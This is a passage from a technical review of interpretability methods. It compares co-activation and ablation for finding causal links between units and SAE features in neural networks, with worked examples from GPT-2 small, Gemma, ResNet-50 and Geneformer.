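Even on variables that do influence each other, a method of this kind can get its arrows from the scale of the data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, explain this with two variables. Let A have a variance of 1, and let B equal A plus independent noise with a variance of 1, so that B's variance is 2. A least-squares method adds the variance of the first variable to the error left in the second:

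| Direction | Original scale | A multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| B → A | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 50 = 52 |

The method chooses the direction with the smaller total, so it is right on the original scale and wrong after the change of units. In effect, it draws the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one.

Ordering variables by variance works well on standard artificial benchmarks because effects tend to accumulate variance from their causes. In simulations by Reisach and colleagues, this order agreed with the causal order along more than 94% of directed paths. Sorting the variables by variance and then running a sparse regression matched two leading methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When the researchers gave every variable the same variance, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise became far less accurate. On a real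 dataset of protein signals, the variance order agreed with the causal order along only 57% of paths, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A unit's variance depends partly on its base rate. If we record activity as ones and zeros, a unit with base rate p has variance p(1 − p), which grows with p up to one half. Our units A and B have variances of 0.09 and 0.0099. Without the sparsity penalty, the total is 0.0991 for A → B and 0.0926 for B → A, so the least-squares method chooses B → A. Coverage puts A above B using the same counts. The two methods choose opposite directions, in both cases because A is active more often.

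Meherab and colleagues fit their graphs by least squares. They don't report rescaling the features to equal variance or comparing their arrows with an order based on variance alone. Either check would be easy to add, but rescaling wouldn't be conclusive, because Reisach and colleagues found that simulated data can contain other patterns that reveal the order even after standardisation.

The objection doesn't apply to the direction of CircuitLasso's edges, as Yin and colleagues point out, because the layers fix the order before the regression begins. Variance can't distort direction in nodewise LASSO graphs either, because their edges have no direction. Scale can still affect which edges CircuitLasso keeps. Yin and colleagues rescale the predicting features but don't describe doing the same for the predicted ones. With the same λ throughout, a predicted feature with large values would keep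 weak links that one with small values would lose.

### The units that nobody measured

All of these methods can mistake the effect of an unmeasured unit for a direct link, but they make different assumptions about such units:

| Method | Units available for conditioning | Source of arrows | Assumption needed to read an edge as direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodewise LASSO graph | Shortlisted features | None | No feature outside the shortlist explains the link |
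| CircuitLasso on SAE features | Features of the previous layer | Layer order | Unmeasured causes add only links weak enough for the penalty to remove |
| Causal Concept Graph | 64 features of one layer | Least-squares fit without loops | No unmeasured cause affects two of the 64 features |

Yin and colleagues state that their method omits some causes. They argue that the penalty removes weak links, whether these come from omitted causes or small real effects, and so leaves a conservative map of the strongest links. That holds only if omitted causes produce weak links. In the chain without B, the false link of 0.18 survives a penalty of 0.1, while a true link of 0.05 would not. The penalty filters links only by strength, and a missing common cause can produce a strong link.

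The assumption behind Causal Concept Graphs is harder to defend. Bello and colleagues assume that each variable has its own independent error, which excludes unmeasured common causes. Meherab and colleagues leave out 192 of the SAE's 256 features, along with whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The features also compete for 13 active places, which makes their errors dependent. Most importantly, all 64 features are computed from the same activation vector, so they share a cause that isn't in the graph.

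Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, infer the direction of some links from the order of the text instead. Their model predicts each feature from features on earlier tokens and from other features on the same token. They prove that the data determine the links up to a known set of ambiguities, and that resolving these to the level of individual features requires further restrictions on the same-token links. The proof assumes that the noise is independent across features and tokens, and normally distributed for at most one feature. A trained network doesn't have such noise, and a topic that runs through a whole paragraph would affect many features on many tokens.

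## Do units that fire together have the same effect on the output?

The methods so far compare units by when they are active, which depends on what drives each unit. What a unit drives in turn is a separate matter. Suppose units U and V both copy a cue for dogs, and a language model computes its logit for "barked" (the score that it turns into a probability) as

logit = base + 2U − 2V

Units U and V are both 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, so their coverage is 1 in both directions, their correlation is 1, and any method that groups units by activity puts them together. But ablating U lowers the logit by 2, while ablating V raises it by 2. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so an experiment on the whole group would not show that each unit affects it.

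Xu describes three possible roles for a group of attention heads that fire together. The heads might carry out a function together, so that removing them harms performance. They might share an input but add little that other heads don't already supply. Or they might all add something that the rest of the network has to compensate for, so that removing them can improve performance. Xu ablated 22 co-firing heads in OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The prediction error fell by 0.65 on the kind of text where the group had appeared and by 1.25 on other text. Ablating random groups of 22 heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20.

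### Upstream and downstream similarity

An early comparison of the two kinds of similarity comes from Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They call a measure upstream if it depends on how inputs affect the units, and downstream if it depends on how the units affect the output or the training error:

| Measure | Kind | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
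| Covariance | Upstream | Their activations vary together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | The same small changes to the input affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Small changes to either affect the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | Changing one alters how strongly the other affects the error |

Each measure also has a normalised version, which makes eight in all.

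The paper measures how similar two units' output sensitivities are by listing how strongly each unit affects each output, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It averages this sum over inputs and then drops the sign. Units with the lists (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a similarity of 0 because they affect different outputs. The lists (2, 0) and (−2, 0) give 4, so this measure would treat U and V as similar. It therefore tests whether co-active units affect the same outputs, but not whether they push those outputs in opposite directions.

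Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits. They used 30 settings that discourage overfitting in different ways, and kept the 249 networks that reached 80% accuracy. Within each layer, they searched for the grouping of units with the highest modularity, a score that compares the similarity inside groups with what chance would produce. They did this with different measures of similarity, then measured how well the resulting groupings matched.

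They had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent groups. The upstream measures usually agreed well with each other, as did the downstream ones, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. The mismatch was only slightly larger in 500 untrained networks.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the downstream measures use gradients instead of ablations, so the mismatch in a language model could be larger or smaller. The finding still undermines the assumption that units that fire together have the same effect on the output.

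### Grouping units by what they contribute

If activity and effect can differ this much, one option is to group units by their effects from the start. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, introduce a method called CODEC that does this. It first calculates each unit's contribution to the output, which in its simplest form is

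contribution = activation × gradient

U's contribution is 1 × 2 = 2, and V's is 1 × (−2) = −2. A ReLU unit's contribution can be negative even though its activation can't, so a highly active unit may be lowering the output.

The simple formula fails when the output has levelled off. If the output is min(1, h) and h is 2, a small change to h has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and the formula gives a contribution of 0. But setting h to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Melander and colleagues therefore use Integrated Gradients, which changes the input in steps from a baseline to the actual image and adds up each unit's effects along the way. If h rises steadily from 0 to 2, it raises the output from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path, so its contribution is 1.

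They applied this to ResNet-50, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph, they calculated how much each convolutional filter, or channel, contributed to the score of the network's top class. They then trained an SAE on the positive contributions. Each entry in its dictionary, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. For comparison, they trained a second SAE on the channels' activations. The two SAEs reconstructed their data about equally well, so a poor fit can't explain the differences between their modes.

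Contribution modes and activation modes were compared by taking the mode of each type that best tracked a given class, ablating its most heavily weighted channels, and measuring accuracy on that class and on a random other class. Eliminating the target class required removing fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. For the "black widow" class, ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected.

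ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images, shows a sharper split between tracking a class and driving it. In the residual stream, activation modes tracked the classes more closely than contribution modes did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, ablating an activation mode's channels hurt other classes more than the class the mode tracked. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels carry information about a class while working against it, as V does with "barked". The test used only ten images per class in each trial, and ablation was less effective overall than in ResNet-50.

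Contribution modes have an advantage in these tests because the method calculates them from the network's output, and the tests measure changes in that output. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that the activations did not provide the same information. The modes also leave out negative contributions, so V would disappear from the analysis instead of forming its own group.

The main limitation for a hierarchy is that every contribution is measured on the network's output, not on another unit. Using a child unit's activation as the target would instead estimate how much each earlier unit contributes to the child.

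### Heads that take over

Ablation measures a unit's effect directly, but it can miss that effect when another unit compensates for the loss. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, which should continue "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Three attention heads called name-movers help write the correct name to the output. Eight others, the backup name-movers, do little of this until the main three are disabled.

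In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by the margin, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. The margin averages 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads ablated | Fall in margin when ablated together | Sum of the falls when ablated one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

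Ablating both groups does nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the small effects in the first two rows understate how much each group matters. When only one group is ablated, the other compensates, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect.

When the main heads are removed, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the model's other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. The heads labeled "backup" therefore account for only about half of the compensation. Much of the rest seems to come from heads that still push against the right name, but less than before.

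### Ablating a head twice

Gong and colleagues use a small model to prove that a backup can be invisible until the main heads fail. Let q be 1 while the main heads work and 0 once they are removed, and let

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where b is the activation of a backup. A third unit, n, has no connection to the output. Both b and n are always 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does, so b and n have the same activation, the same gradient of zero and the same ablation effect of zero. Once q is 0, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

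Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed:

growth = E(effect with main heads removed) − E(effect in the intact model)

A backup should have a large growth score. A head that matters equally in both conditions should score zero, however important it is.

E is the size of the change in the model's logits. For each prompt, it is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with every token weighted by its original probability. If all logits fall by 3, E is zero because the model's predictions stay the same. This prevents a shift shared by all logits from being counted as an effect on the output. When Xu ablated nine co-firing heads in another model, Pythia 1B, the logit for the correct token fell by 3.00 but the prediction error rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes the difference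 to later parts of the model making up for the loss. However, the competing logits must have fallen by nearly as much for both figures to hold, so most of the drop could be a shared shift. Accuracy did fall from 28% to 21%, so the ablation changed some predictions.

For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 runs of the prompts beyond the original one. Ablating every possible trio of the model's 144 heads would take 487,344 runs. The method needs fewer because the researcher specifies the three main heads in advance. The score combines all of a candidate's interactions with those three heads, so it can't show which of them a backup covers for.

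Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backup heads above other heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
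| Effect of ablating the head with main heads removed | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the main heads | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads with similar depth, damage to the margin and effect on the logits lowered the AUC to about 0.40. Even with the right heads removed, only four of the eight top-ranked candidates were known backups.

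A high growth score doesn't establish a causal edge from the main heads to a backup. In the small model, b's effect on the output changes even though b stays at 1. In GPT-2 small, however, the main heads do influence the backups. Gong and colleagues also measured the heads' outputs, and found that removing all three main heads increased the backups' outputs by 15% on average, compared with 0.6% for random heads. Freezing the backups at their original outputs then lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

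### The right neighbourhood, the wrong role

The co-activation score in the table requires no ablation. It is the average absolute correlation between the size of a head's output and the size of each main head's output in the intact model. This simple score nearly matches conditional co-ablation, which is good evidence that co-activation can locate related units. The known backups came from experiments that removed the main heads, and this might favour conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore also assembled a set of five weakly contributing heads without removing anything. On this set, co-activation scored 0.955 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983.

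Co-activation succeeds partly because its score tends to favour late layers, and all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among heads in those three layers alone, co-activation's AUC is 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

The larger difference appeared when they tested what the selected heads do. They took the top eight heads by each score, ablated them together with the main heads, and measured how far the resulting margin was from the one they got by ablating the main heads and the known backups. A smaller distance means a closer match to the backups' role. They also froze each set after removing the main heads, as they had done with the backups:

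| Heads selected | Known backups included | Distance from the backups' effect | Fall in margin when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.79 | 1.97 |
| Random heads | 0.25 on average | 1.24 | 0.27 |

Choosing eight heads by co-activation found more backups than choosing them at random, but ablating those heads reproduced the backups' effect on the margin less well. Conditional co-ablation did only 0.25 better than random selection, so it didn't isolate the backups cleanly either.

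Another test compared how a circuit of selected heads and the full model respond to losing the main heads. When the circuit excluded the backup heads, the two responses differed by 0.47. Adding the co-activation heads to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.40, and adding the conditional co-ablation heads reduced it to 0.24.

Freezing the co-activation heads lowered the margin by more than three times as much as freezing the backups, so they clearly matter when the main heads fail. A related result suggests how heads can matter so much and still have the wrong role. A score that measures how much a head's direct contribution to the margin changes after the removal had an AUC of 0.971, higher than that of conditional co-ablation. But its top eight repeatedly included a *negative name-mover*, a head that works against the right name. Some made-up contributions to the margin show how this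 could happen:

| Head | With main heads | Without main heads | Effect of freezing it | Effect of ablating it after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Opposing head | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Both heads help the model recover, so freezing either lowers the margin. But the opposing head helps by pushing less hard in the wrong direction, and ablating it raises the margin. The direct-contribution score selected heads with a large freezing effect (1.62) and a poor match to the backups' role (1.33). The co-activation heads show the same combination, so they may include opposing heads too, but results for a whole set can't show whether they do.

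These comparisons rest on eight backups in one circuit of a small, old model. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of tokens, where conditional co-ablation beat co-activation in six. However, they judged a selection in that test by how much damage ablating it did. They reject this criterion for GPT-2 small because ablating heads with an unrelated role can also do a lot of damage. A gradient-based score did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average.

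### When ablating a parent changes nothing

The same problem affects tests of a hierarchy's links. Suppose a child unit computes

child = min(1, P₁ + P₂)

and both parents are active with a value of 1. Only ablating both lowers the child, so testing one parent at a time would miss two real causal edges. Removing P₁ first and then ablating P₂ reveals the dependence.

Integrated Gradients can also detect it. If both parents rise steadily from 0 to 1, the child reaches its maximum halfway along the path, and the method assigns each parent a contribution of 0.5. But in GPT-2 small, a version of this method ranked the backup heads with an AUC of only 0.581. It varied one layer at a time, so the main heads in earlier layers were still working normally.

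P₁ and P₂ are redundant before any ablation, whereas GPT-2's backups change their output in response to the ablation. A backup can only respond this way if it runs after the parent and before the child. Measuring a child immediately after its parent's layer therefore rules out this kind of self-repair, but not redundancy.

Some training methods may make redundancy more common. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which silences random units during training, made units within a group behave like near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is silent. Near-copies would co-activate almost perfectly, and ablating any one of them might change the output very little.

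If ablating a parent has no effect on the child, the units most co-active with that parent are reasonable candidates to ablate along with it. The researcher should also ablate each unit alone, because opposite effects, like those of U and V, cancel when both units are removed. For a pair of possible parents, this takes four runs: one with both intact, two with a single unit ablated, and one with both ablated.

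## Do co-activation links between layers survive intervention?

A feature can influence features in later layers, but not those in earlier layers or in the same SAE. A high correlation between a feature in layer 4 and one in layer 5 is therefore a reasonable place to look for a causal edge. Confirming the edge requires ablating the earlier feature and measuring the later one, which few of the studies that draw such links have done.

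### Following features through GPT-2 small

An early map of links between layers comes from Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They compared the features of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small. Each layer's SAE has 24,576 features, which gives more than six billion pairs. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and calculated four measures for every pair:

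| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two features' values rise and fall together |
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens with both active / tokens with either active |
| Necessity | Share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier one is active |
| Sufficiency | Share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later one is active |

Necessity and sufficiency are new names for a pair's two activation coverages. These names are stronger than the counts justify, because a cause is necessary only if removing it stops the effect. For every measure except correlation, a feature counted as active only when its activation exceeded 20% of its highest value. This threshold excludes weak activations like those that distorted the results for the time feature.

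Balcells and colleagues call a feature "passed through" if the next layer has a feature that correlates with it at 0.95 or more. They based this cut-off on an experiment in which a person judged whether pairs of features had equivalent meanings, using GPT-3.5 descriptions that were sometimes wrong. They followed one feature for panic through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. But more than half of the features in each layer had no such counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and in later layers the share reached 80%.

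The researchers suspect that features that seem to disappear at the next layer split or merge with others. If that layer's SAE had just failed to represent the missing features, they should appear in its reconstruction error, but the researchers found no sign of them there.

Some features looked like logical combinations of features in earlier layers. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonia. The researchers read this as an approximate AND. They also found approximate ORs, such as a feature for "Life" that was active whenever either of two features for names containing "Life" was active in the previous layer.

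These counts test only half of each logical relation. Suppose both layer-1 features are active on the same 1,000 tokens, and the Estonia feature is active on 100 of them. Necessity is 1 for both, but an AND would be active on all 1,000 tokens. An OR must also be inactive whenever both of its inputs are inactive, and sufficiency doesn't measure that.

Balcells and colleagues tested for influence by ablating the earlier feature in a pair and recording the average change in the later one. They divided the feature pairs into ten bands of similarity and sampled ten pairs per band from each of the eleven pairs of layers. The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard. They conclude that the measures are at least weak indicators of causal effect, and that their graph is primarily correlational.

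Part of that rise may come from how often the two features are active together rather than how strongly one influences the other. An inactive feature can't fall any further, so ablation can lower the later feature only on tokens where it is active, and pairs that overlap more have more such tokens. An effect averaged over a batch of text would therefore tend to rise with overlap even if the effect on each shared token were the same for every pair.

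### Copies in the residual stream

Many of the strongest links between layers probably reflect copying. One layer changes the residual stream from h to

h + L(h)

where L(h) is everything its attention heads and MLP add. Suppose features in the SAEs before and after the layer both read the stream in the same direction. If L(h) has no component in that direction, the two features have the same value on every token. Their correlation is 1, although the layer has computed nothing that concerns them. If the layer adds unrelated variation with a tenth of the original variance, the correlation is still 1/√1.1, or 0.95.

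Copies also pass an ordinary ablation test. Ablating a feature with value f and decoder direction d subtracts fd from the stream. If the later feature reads the stream along e, its input changes by

−f(e·d) + e·[L(h − fd) − L(h)]

The first term is the part of the stream that the layer would have carried forward unchanged, and the second is the layer's response to the ablation. If f is 3, e·d is 0.9 and the layer does not respond, the later feature still falls by 2.7, provided its activation was at least 2.7 before the ablation.

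Changing the earlier feature changes the later one, so the link between them meets the definition of a causal edge. But the two features are nearly two readings of the same vector, so an arrow between them does not describe a step in the model's computation. Balcells and colleagues note that passed-through features take up space in a dictionary without adding new information.

Copying a feature from one layer to the next can also produce a parent-child link. If an early feature for animals persists in the residual stream, a later layer's SAE may have a version of it alongside a new feature for dogs. The early animal feature is then the parent of both, but only its link to the dog feature could reflect something the later layer computed.

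### Groups that steer the answer

Deng and colleagues used correlations between layers to find groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that they could ablate or amplify together. For each prompt, they kept every feature that was among its layer's five most active on at least one token. They linked features in adjacent layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features with a base rate above 1% in a large body of text and treated each connected group of the remaining features as a component.

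Each prompt combined a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". The tasks covered three facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five operations on 8 verbs, such as giving the past tense. To steer the model, the researchers ablated the components for what the prompt mentioned and amplified components for something else. When they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's language, for example, the model answered "English". These are the shares of attempts that produced the intended answer:

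| What they replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Results for individual verb relations vary widely around the average, from 81% for giving the first letter and 31% for capitalising to zero for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent such relations better than components of this kind do.

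The results for countries and translation are strong evidence that these groups have specific effects on the output. The steering prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components, so the groups are not tied to one template. Ablating translation components left accuracy on country facts at 100% and reduced accuracy on other translation questions to 83%. Ablating the verb components had less specific effects, lowering accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

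Using a group also worked better than using just the feature with the largest ablation effect, which gave 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task. However, a group makes a larger change to the model. Testing whether the correlation links helped would require comparing each component with an equally large set of features from the same layers, chosen without the links.

The correlation method produced several components per prompt, of which two or three typically had much larger ablation effects than the rest. Deng and colleagues then selected the final components by hand, partly by looking at how ablation changed the model's answers. For translation and verbs, they merged several components. The success rates therefore apply to the selected components, and an average component would presumably do worse.

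### The edges inside a component

None of the steering results tests a link between two features, because the researchers directly change every feature in the component, across all its layers. When they ablate a component, they set its later members to zero too, so an early member's influence on them can't be observed. When they amplify one, an early member may still affect a later one, but they also raise the later member directly, and the two effects can't be separated using the model's answer. The intervention uses only the list of features, so deleting or reversing the links drawn between them would not change the steering results.

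Deng and colleagues also ablated features one at a time, but they measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities, not in the linked features.

The correlations are computed from very little text. A typical prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then begins the same sentence for a fourth, about 30 tokens in all. "China" might appear only once. Any two features that are active on that token and no other have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever their values, because each feature has only one non-zero activation in the prompt. If five such features are active in each of two adjacent layers, that one token produces 25 perfect links. A feature for China would be linked as strongly to a feature for words beginning with "Ch" as to another feature for China.

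The cut-off is more selective when features are active on several tokens. If two features are active on the same two tokens out of 30, one with values of 4 and 2 and the other with values of 2 and 4, their correlation is 0.79, so they are not linked. But a component for a country may be little more than a list of the less common features that are active on its name and no other word in the prompt.

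Such a list could still be useful for steering, since those features probably carry much of what the model represents about the country. It would also recur across prompts. Deng and colleagues found that questions about China's capital and currency produced identical top components, but both prompts contain the word "China", so this consistency does not show that the links are right. The China component also extends through nearly all the layers, which is what copying would produce.

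A longer text would make the correlations more informative. In a few hundred sentences about China, the correlation between a feature for the country and a feature for "Ch" would fall, because "Beijing" would activate only the first and "Chile" only the second.

### Overlapping targets in a single-cell model

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows that ablating features and measuring others is practical on a larger scale. The main model, Geneformer, is an 18-layer transformer that reads a cell's genes in order of their activity. Kendiukhov ablated 120 source features in four of its layers, one at a time, and measured every feature in the later layers across 200 cells. Two features counted as linked if the average change in the later one was more than half a standard deviation and the change went in the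 same direction in more than 70% of cells.

Unlike the steering experiments, ablation tests influence between features directly. For about 80% of the edges, ablating the source feature lowered the target's activation. This means the source was supporting the target, although Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory. Where ablation raised the target's activation, some of the increases may come from competition between features in the Top-K SAEs rather than from the model.

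The density of the graph is uncertain because the paper reports 52,116 edges, but its counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872. Copying is also a concern here. A layer 5 feature for DNA metabolism affects features with the same label in layers 6 and 10. Kendiukhov describes this as the process reinforcing itself, but a vector that stays in the residual stream would give the same result.

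Kendiukhov then compared the ablation graph with a co-activation graph for the same model. The co-activation graph used pointwise mutual information, the base-2 logarithm of lift. Between 91% and 95% of the features that were targets of ablation were also targets in the co-activation graph. Kendiukhov concludes that this overlap validates both methods.

But the two graphs had no source features in common, because one analysis chose features with the best biological annotations and the other chose features that were often active together. No edge can therefore appear in both graphs, so the overlap between them cannot confirm any edge. For example, suppose ablating X changes Z, and Y is often active together with Z. The comparison counts Z as an agreement, even if X and Z are never active together and Y has no effect on Z.

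Even as evidence about targets, the overlap is close to what chance would produce. The co-activation graph includes most of the 4,608 features in each target layer, so most randomly chosen features would be among its targets:

| Layers | Co-activation targets | Overlap expected by chance | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

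The expected overlap is the number of co-activation targets divided by 4,608. The first difference is about two standard deviations of random sampling, and the others are less than one. These expected overlaps may be too low, because a feature that is never active can't be a target in the co-activation graph and is unlikely to be one in the other graph. If 300 features in layer 5 were never active, the expected overlap there would be 4,101 / 4,308, or 95.2%, higher than the actual overlap.

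An informative comparison would use the same sources in both graphs and count the shared edges. Suppose one source has 500 ablation targets and 400 co-activation targets among the 4,608 features of a later layer. The two sets would share about 43 targets by chance (500 × 400 / 4,608). An overlap of 200 would be good evidence that co-activation helps find causal edges.

The expected number should be calculated from random targets with similar base rates. An ablation has more chances to change a feature that is active in most cells, and such a feature may also meet the criteria for co-activation more easily. If both methods favoured such features, the raw figure of 43 would be too low.

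### Two graphs over the same features

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compare co-occurrence with mechanism more deliberately. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma 2 model, using SAEs with about 65,000 features each at layers 20 and 21. They kept features that were more characteristic of this book than of textbooks on world history and geology, or that were concentrated in particular parts of it. An automated review of example sentences then removed features that did not seem to concern biology.

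Their first graph links features by Jaccard similarity, counting two features as occurring together if both are active in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter. When they plotted activity on this graph, chapters occupied compact regions, and sections within a chapter had distinct centres. The filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, so some of this pattern was likely to appear anyway. The pattern supports reading the graph as a map of features with similar activity.

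The second graph uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of part of a model instead of rebuilding the input. Each entry in its dictionary reads certain directions before the layer and writes others after it. An arrow runs from a source feature in layer 20 to a target feature in layer 21 if some active entry connects them. In the simplest case, an entry that reads the source with a weight of 0.5 and writes to the target with a weight of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the target for each unit of source activity.

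Unlike co-activation, the weights indicate how one feature could affect another. But the arrows are still predictions, because the transcoder only approximates the model and another route could cancel the contribution. Winnicki and colleagues describe their transcoder as predicting the full residual stream, so it also has to reproduce whatever the layer passes through unchanged. They did not ablate source features to check the arrows, and they suggest replacing the current weights with ones based on attribution, which traces contributions through the model itself.

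The co-occurrence and mechanism graphs use the same filtered features but connect different pairs of them. Co-occurrence links join features within one layer, while mechanism links run from layer 20 to layer 21. To measure how often a co-occurrence link is also a mechanism link, one would have to calculate co-occurrence across the two layers.

Agreement between the two graphs would still be hard to interpret, because the strength of a mechanism arrow on a given sentence depends partly on whether the source and target are active there. Pairs that occur together would therefore tend to have stronger links in both graphs. Ablation would provide a measure without this bias.

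Deng and colleagues also tried their method with transcoders instead of SAEs. It recovered some translation features that other researchers had selected by hand, and steering with the resulting components succeeded about 27% of the time. This experiment again tested groups of features by their effect on the model's answers.

### Ablation by moving the input

Zeroing a unit can create unfamiliar states, so *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) instead changes the input in small steps until the unit becomes inactive. Every other unit takes whatever value the new input gives it. If a second unit changes by more than a set margin across 128 inputs, the method draws an arrow from the first to the second. It also records how much the first unit's activity had to fall before the change became detectable.

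The result is a directed simplicial complex, which extends a graph from pairs to larger groups. An arrow joins two units, and a three-unit simplex (a, b, c) means that suppressing a and b together changes c. The complex can contain this simplex only if it also contains arrows from a to b, a to c and b to c.

Bleher tested the method on small networks that classify points by the quadrant of the plane they lie in. In a hand-built network, one first-layer unit has the value x when x is positive, and another has the value y when y is positive. For points well inside the upper-right quadrant, a second-layer unit adds the two. At the point (2, 2), the two ways of ablating the second-layer unit give different results:

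| | x unit | y unit | Quadrant unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original point | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Quadrant unit set to zero | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Point moved until the quadrant unit is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the quadrant unit to zero does not affect the units that feed it. But moving the point along the shortest route that switches the quadrant unit off also switches off the units that feed it, so the complex has arrows from the quadrant unit back to the x and y units, even though the network has no such connections.

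The complex has ten arrows for each quadrant, but only four match direct connections in the network. Four others run from the second layer to the first, and two join units in the same layer. Bleher explains that the backward arrows are there because the quadrant unit cannot be switched off without reducing its inputs. That is true across the inputs the network can receive, but it does not make the arrows causal edges. Changing the network's input can affect every unit, because the input is their common cause, whereas ordinary ablation holds the input fixed.

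The larger groups also have problems. The quadrant unit responds to a combination of x and y, but the complex has no simplex with x and y as joint causes, because suppressing either one leaves the other unchanged. When a group passes, the test shows only that suppressing its members together has an effect, not whether suppressing one would have been enough. Untrained networks also gave complexes similar in size to those from trained networks, so a large complex is not evidence of learned structure.

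The gradual suppression is still worth borrowing. A researcher can reduce a parent feature P to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal value while keeping the text the same. If P is normally 1 and the child is min(1, 2P), the child stays at 1 until P falls below one half, while another child might decline steadily from the first reduction. Small reductions also stay closer to normal activity, so an effect that appears at 75% is less likely to come from putting the model in an unusual state.

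### A direct test of an edge

A direct test would ablate the source, measure the target, and compare the result with similar pairs that co-activation does not link. Suppose the candidate source is an animal feature in layer 5 and the target is a dog feature in layer 6. The researcher first calculates co-activation on one collection of text, then runs the test on another:

1. Find tokens on which both features are active and record the target's normal value.
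2. Subtract the source's contribution from the residual stream, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and record the target again.
3. Repeat this with a control source from layer 5 that has a similar base rate and is active on the same tokens, but whose lift with the target over the whole text is close to 1.
4. Compare the falls in the target over many linked pairs and their controls.

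A feature for the subject of a sentence might be a suitable control for the animal feature. It is active on "dog" in "The dog slept", but also on many subjects unrelated to dogs. If ablating it lowers the dog feature's activation as much as ablating the animal feature does, the high co-activation of the animal and dog features did not help identify a stronger influence.

In the GPT-2 comparison, closely related pairs had more opportunities to show a fall. Using tokens where both features are active prevents this problem. The control should also remove a vector of similar length, since larger changes to the stream tend to disturb more features. It should be the same number of layers before the target, because effects fade with distance. In Geneformer, features in layer 0 each had more than 200 significant edges to each of the next five layers, but 58 to layer 17.

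Finding controls takes a lot of text. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens will be active together on about one token in 10,000, so finding 50 shared tokens requires about 500,000 tokens of text. If both base rates are 0.1%, the same test needs 50 million. This is feasible because recording activations takes little compute, and only the shared tokens need ablations.

To separate copying from computation, the researcher can run the layer's attention heads and MLP on the ablated stream but add their output to the original stream:

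h + L(h − fd)

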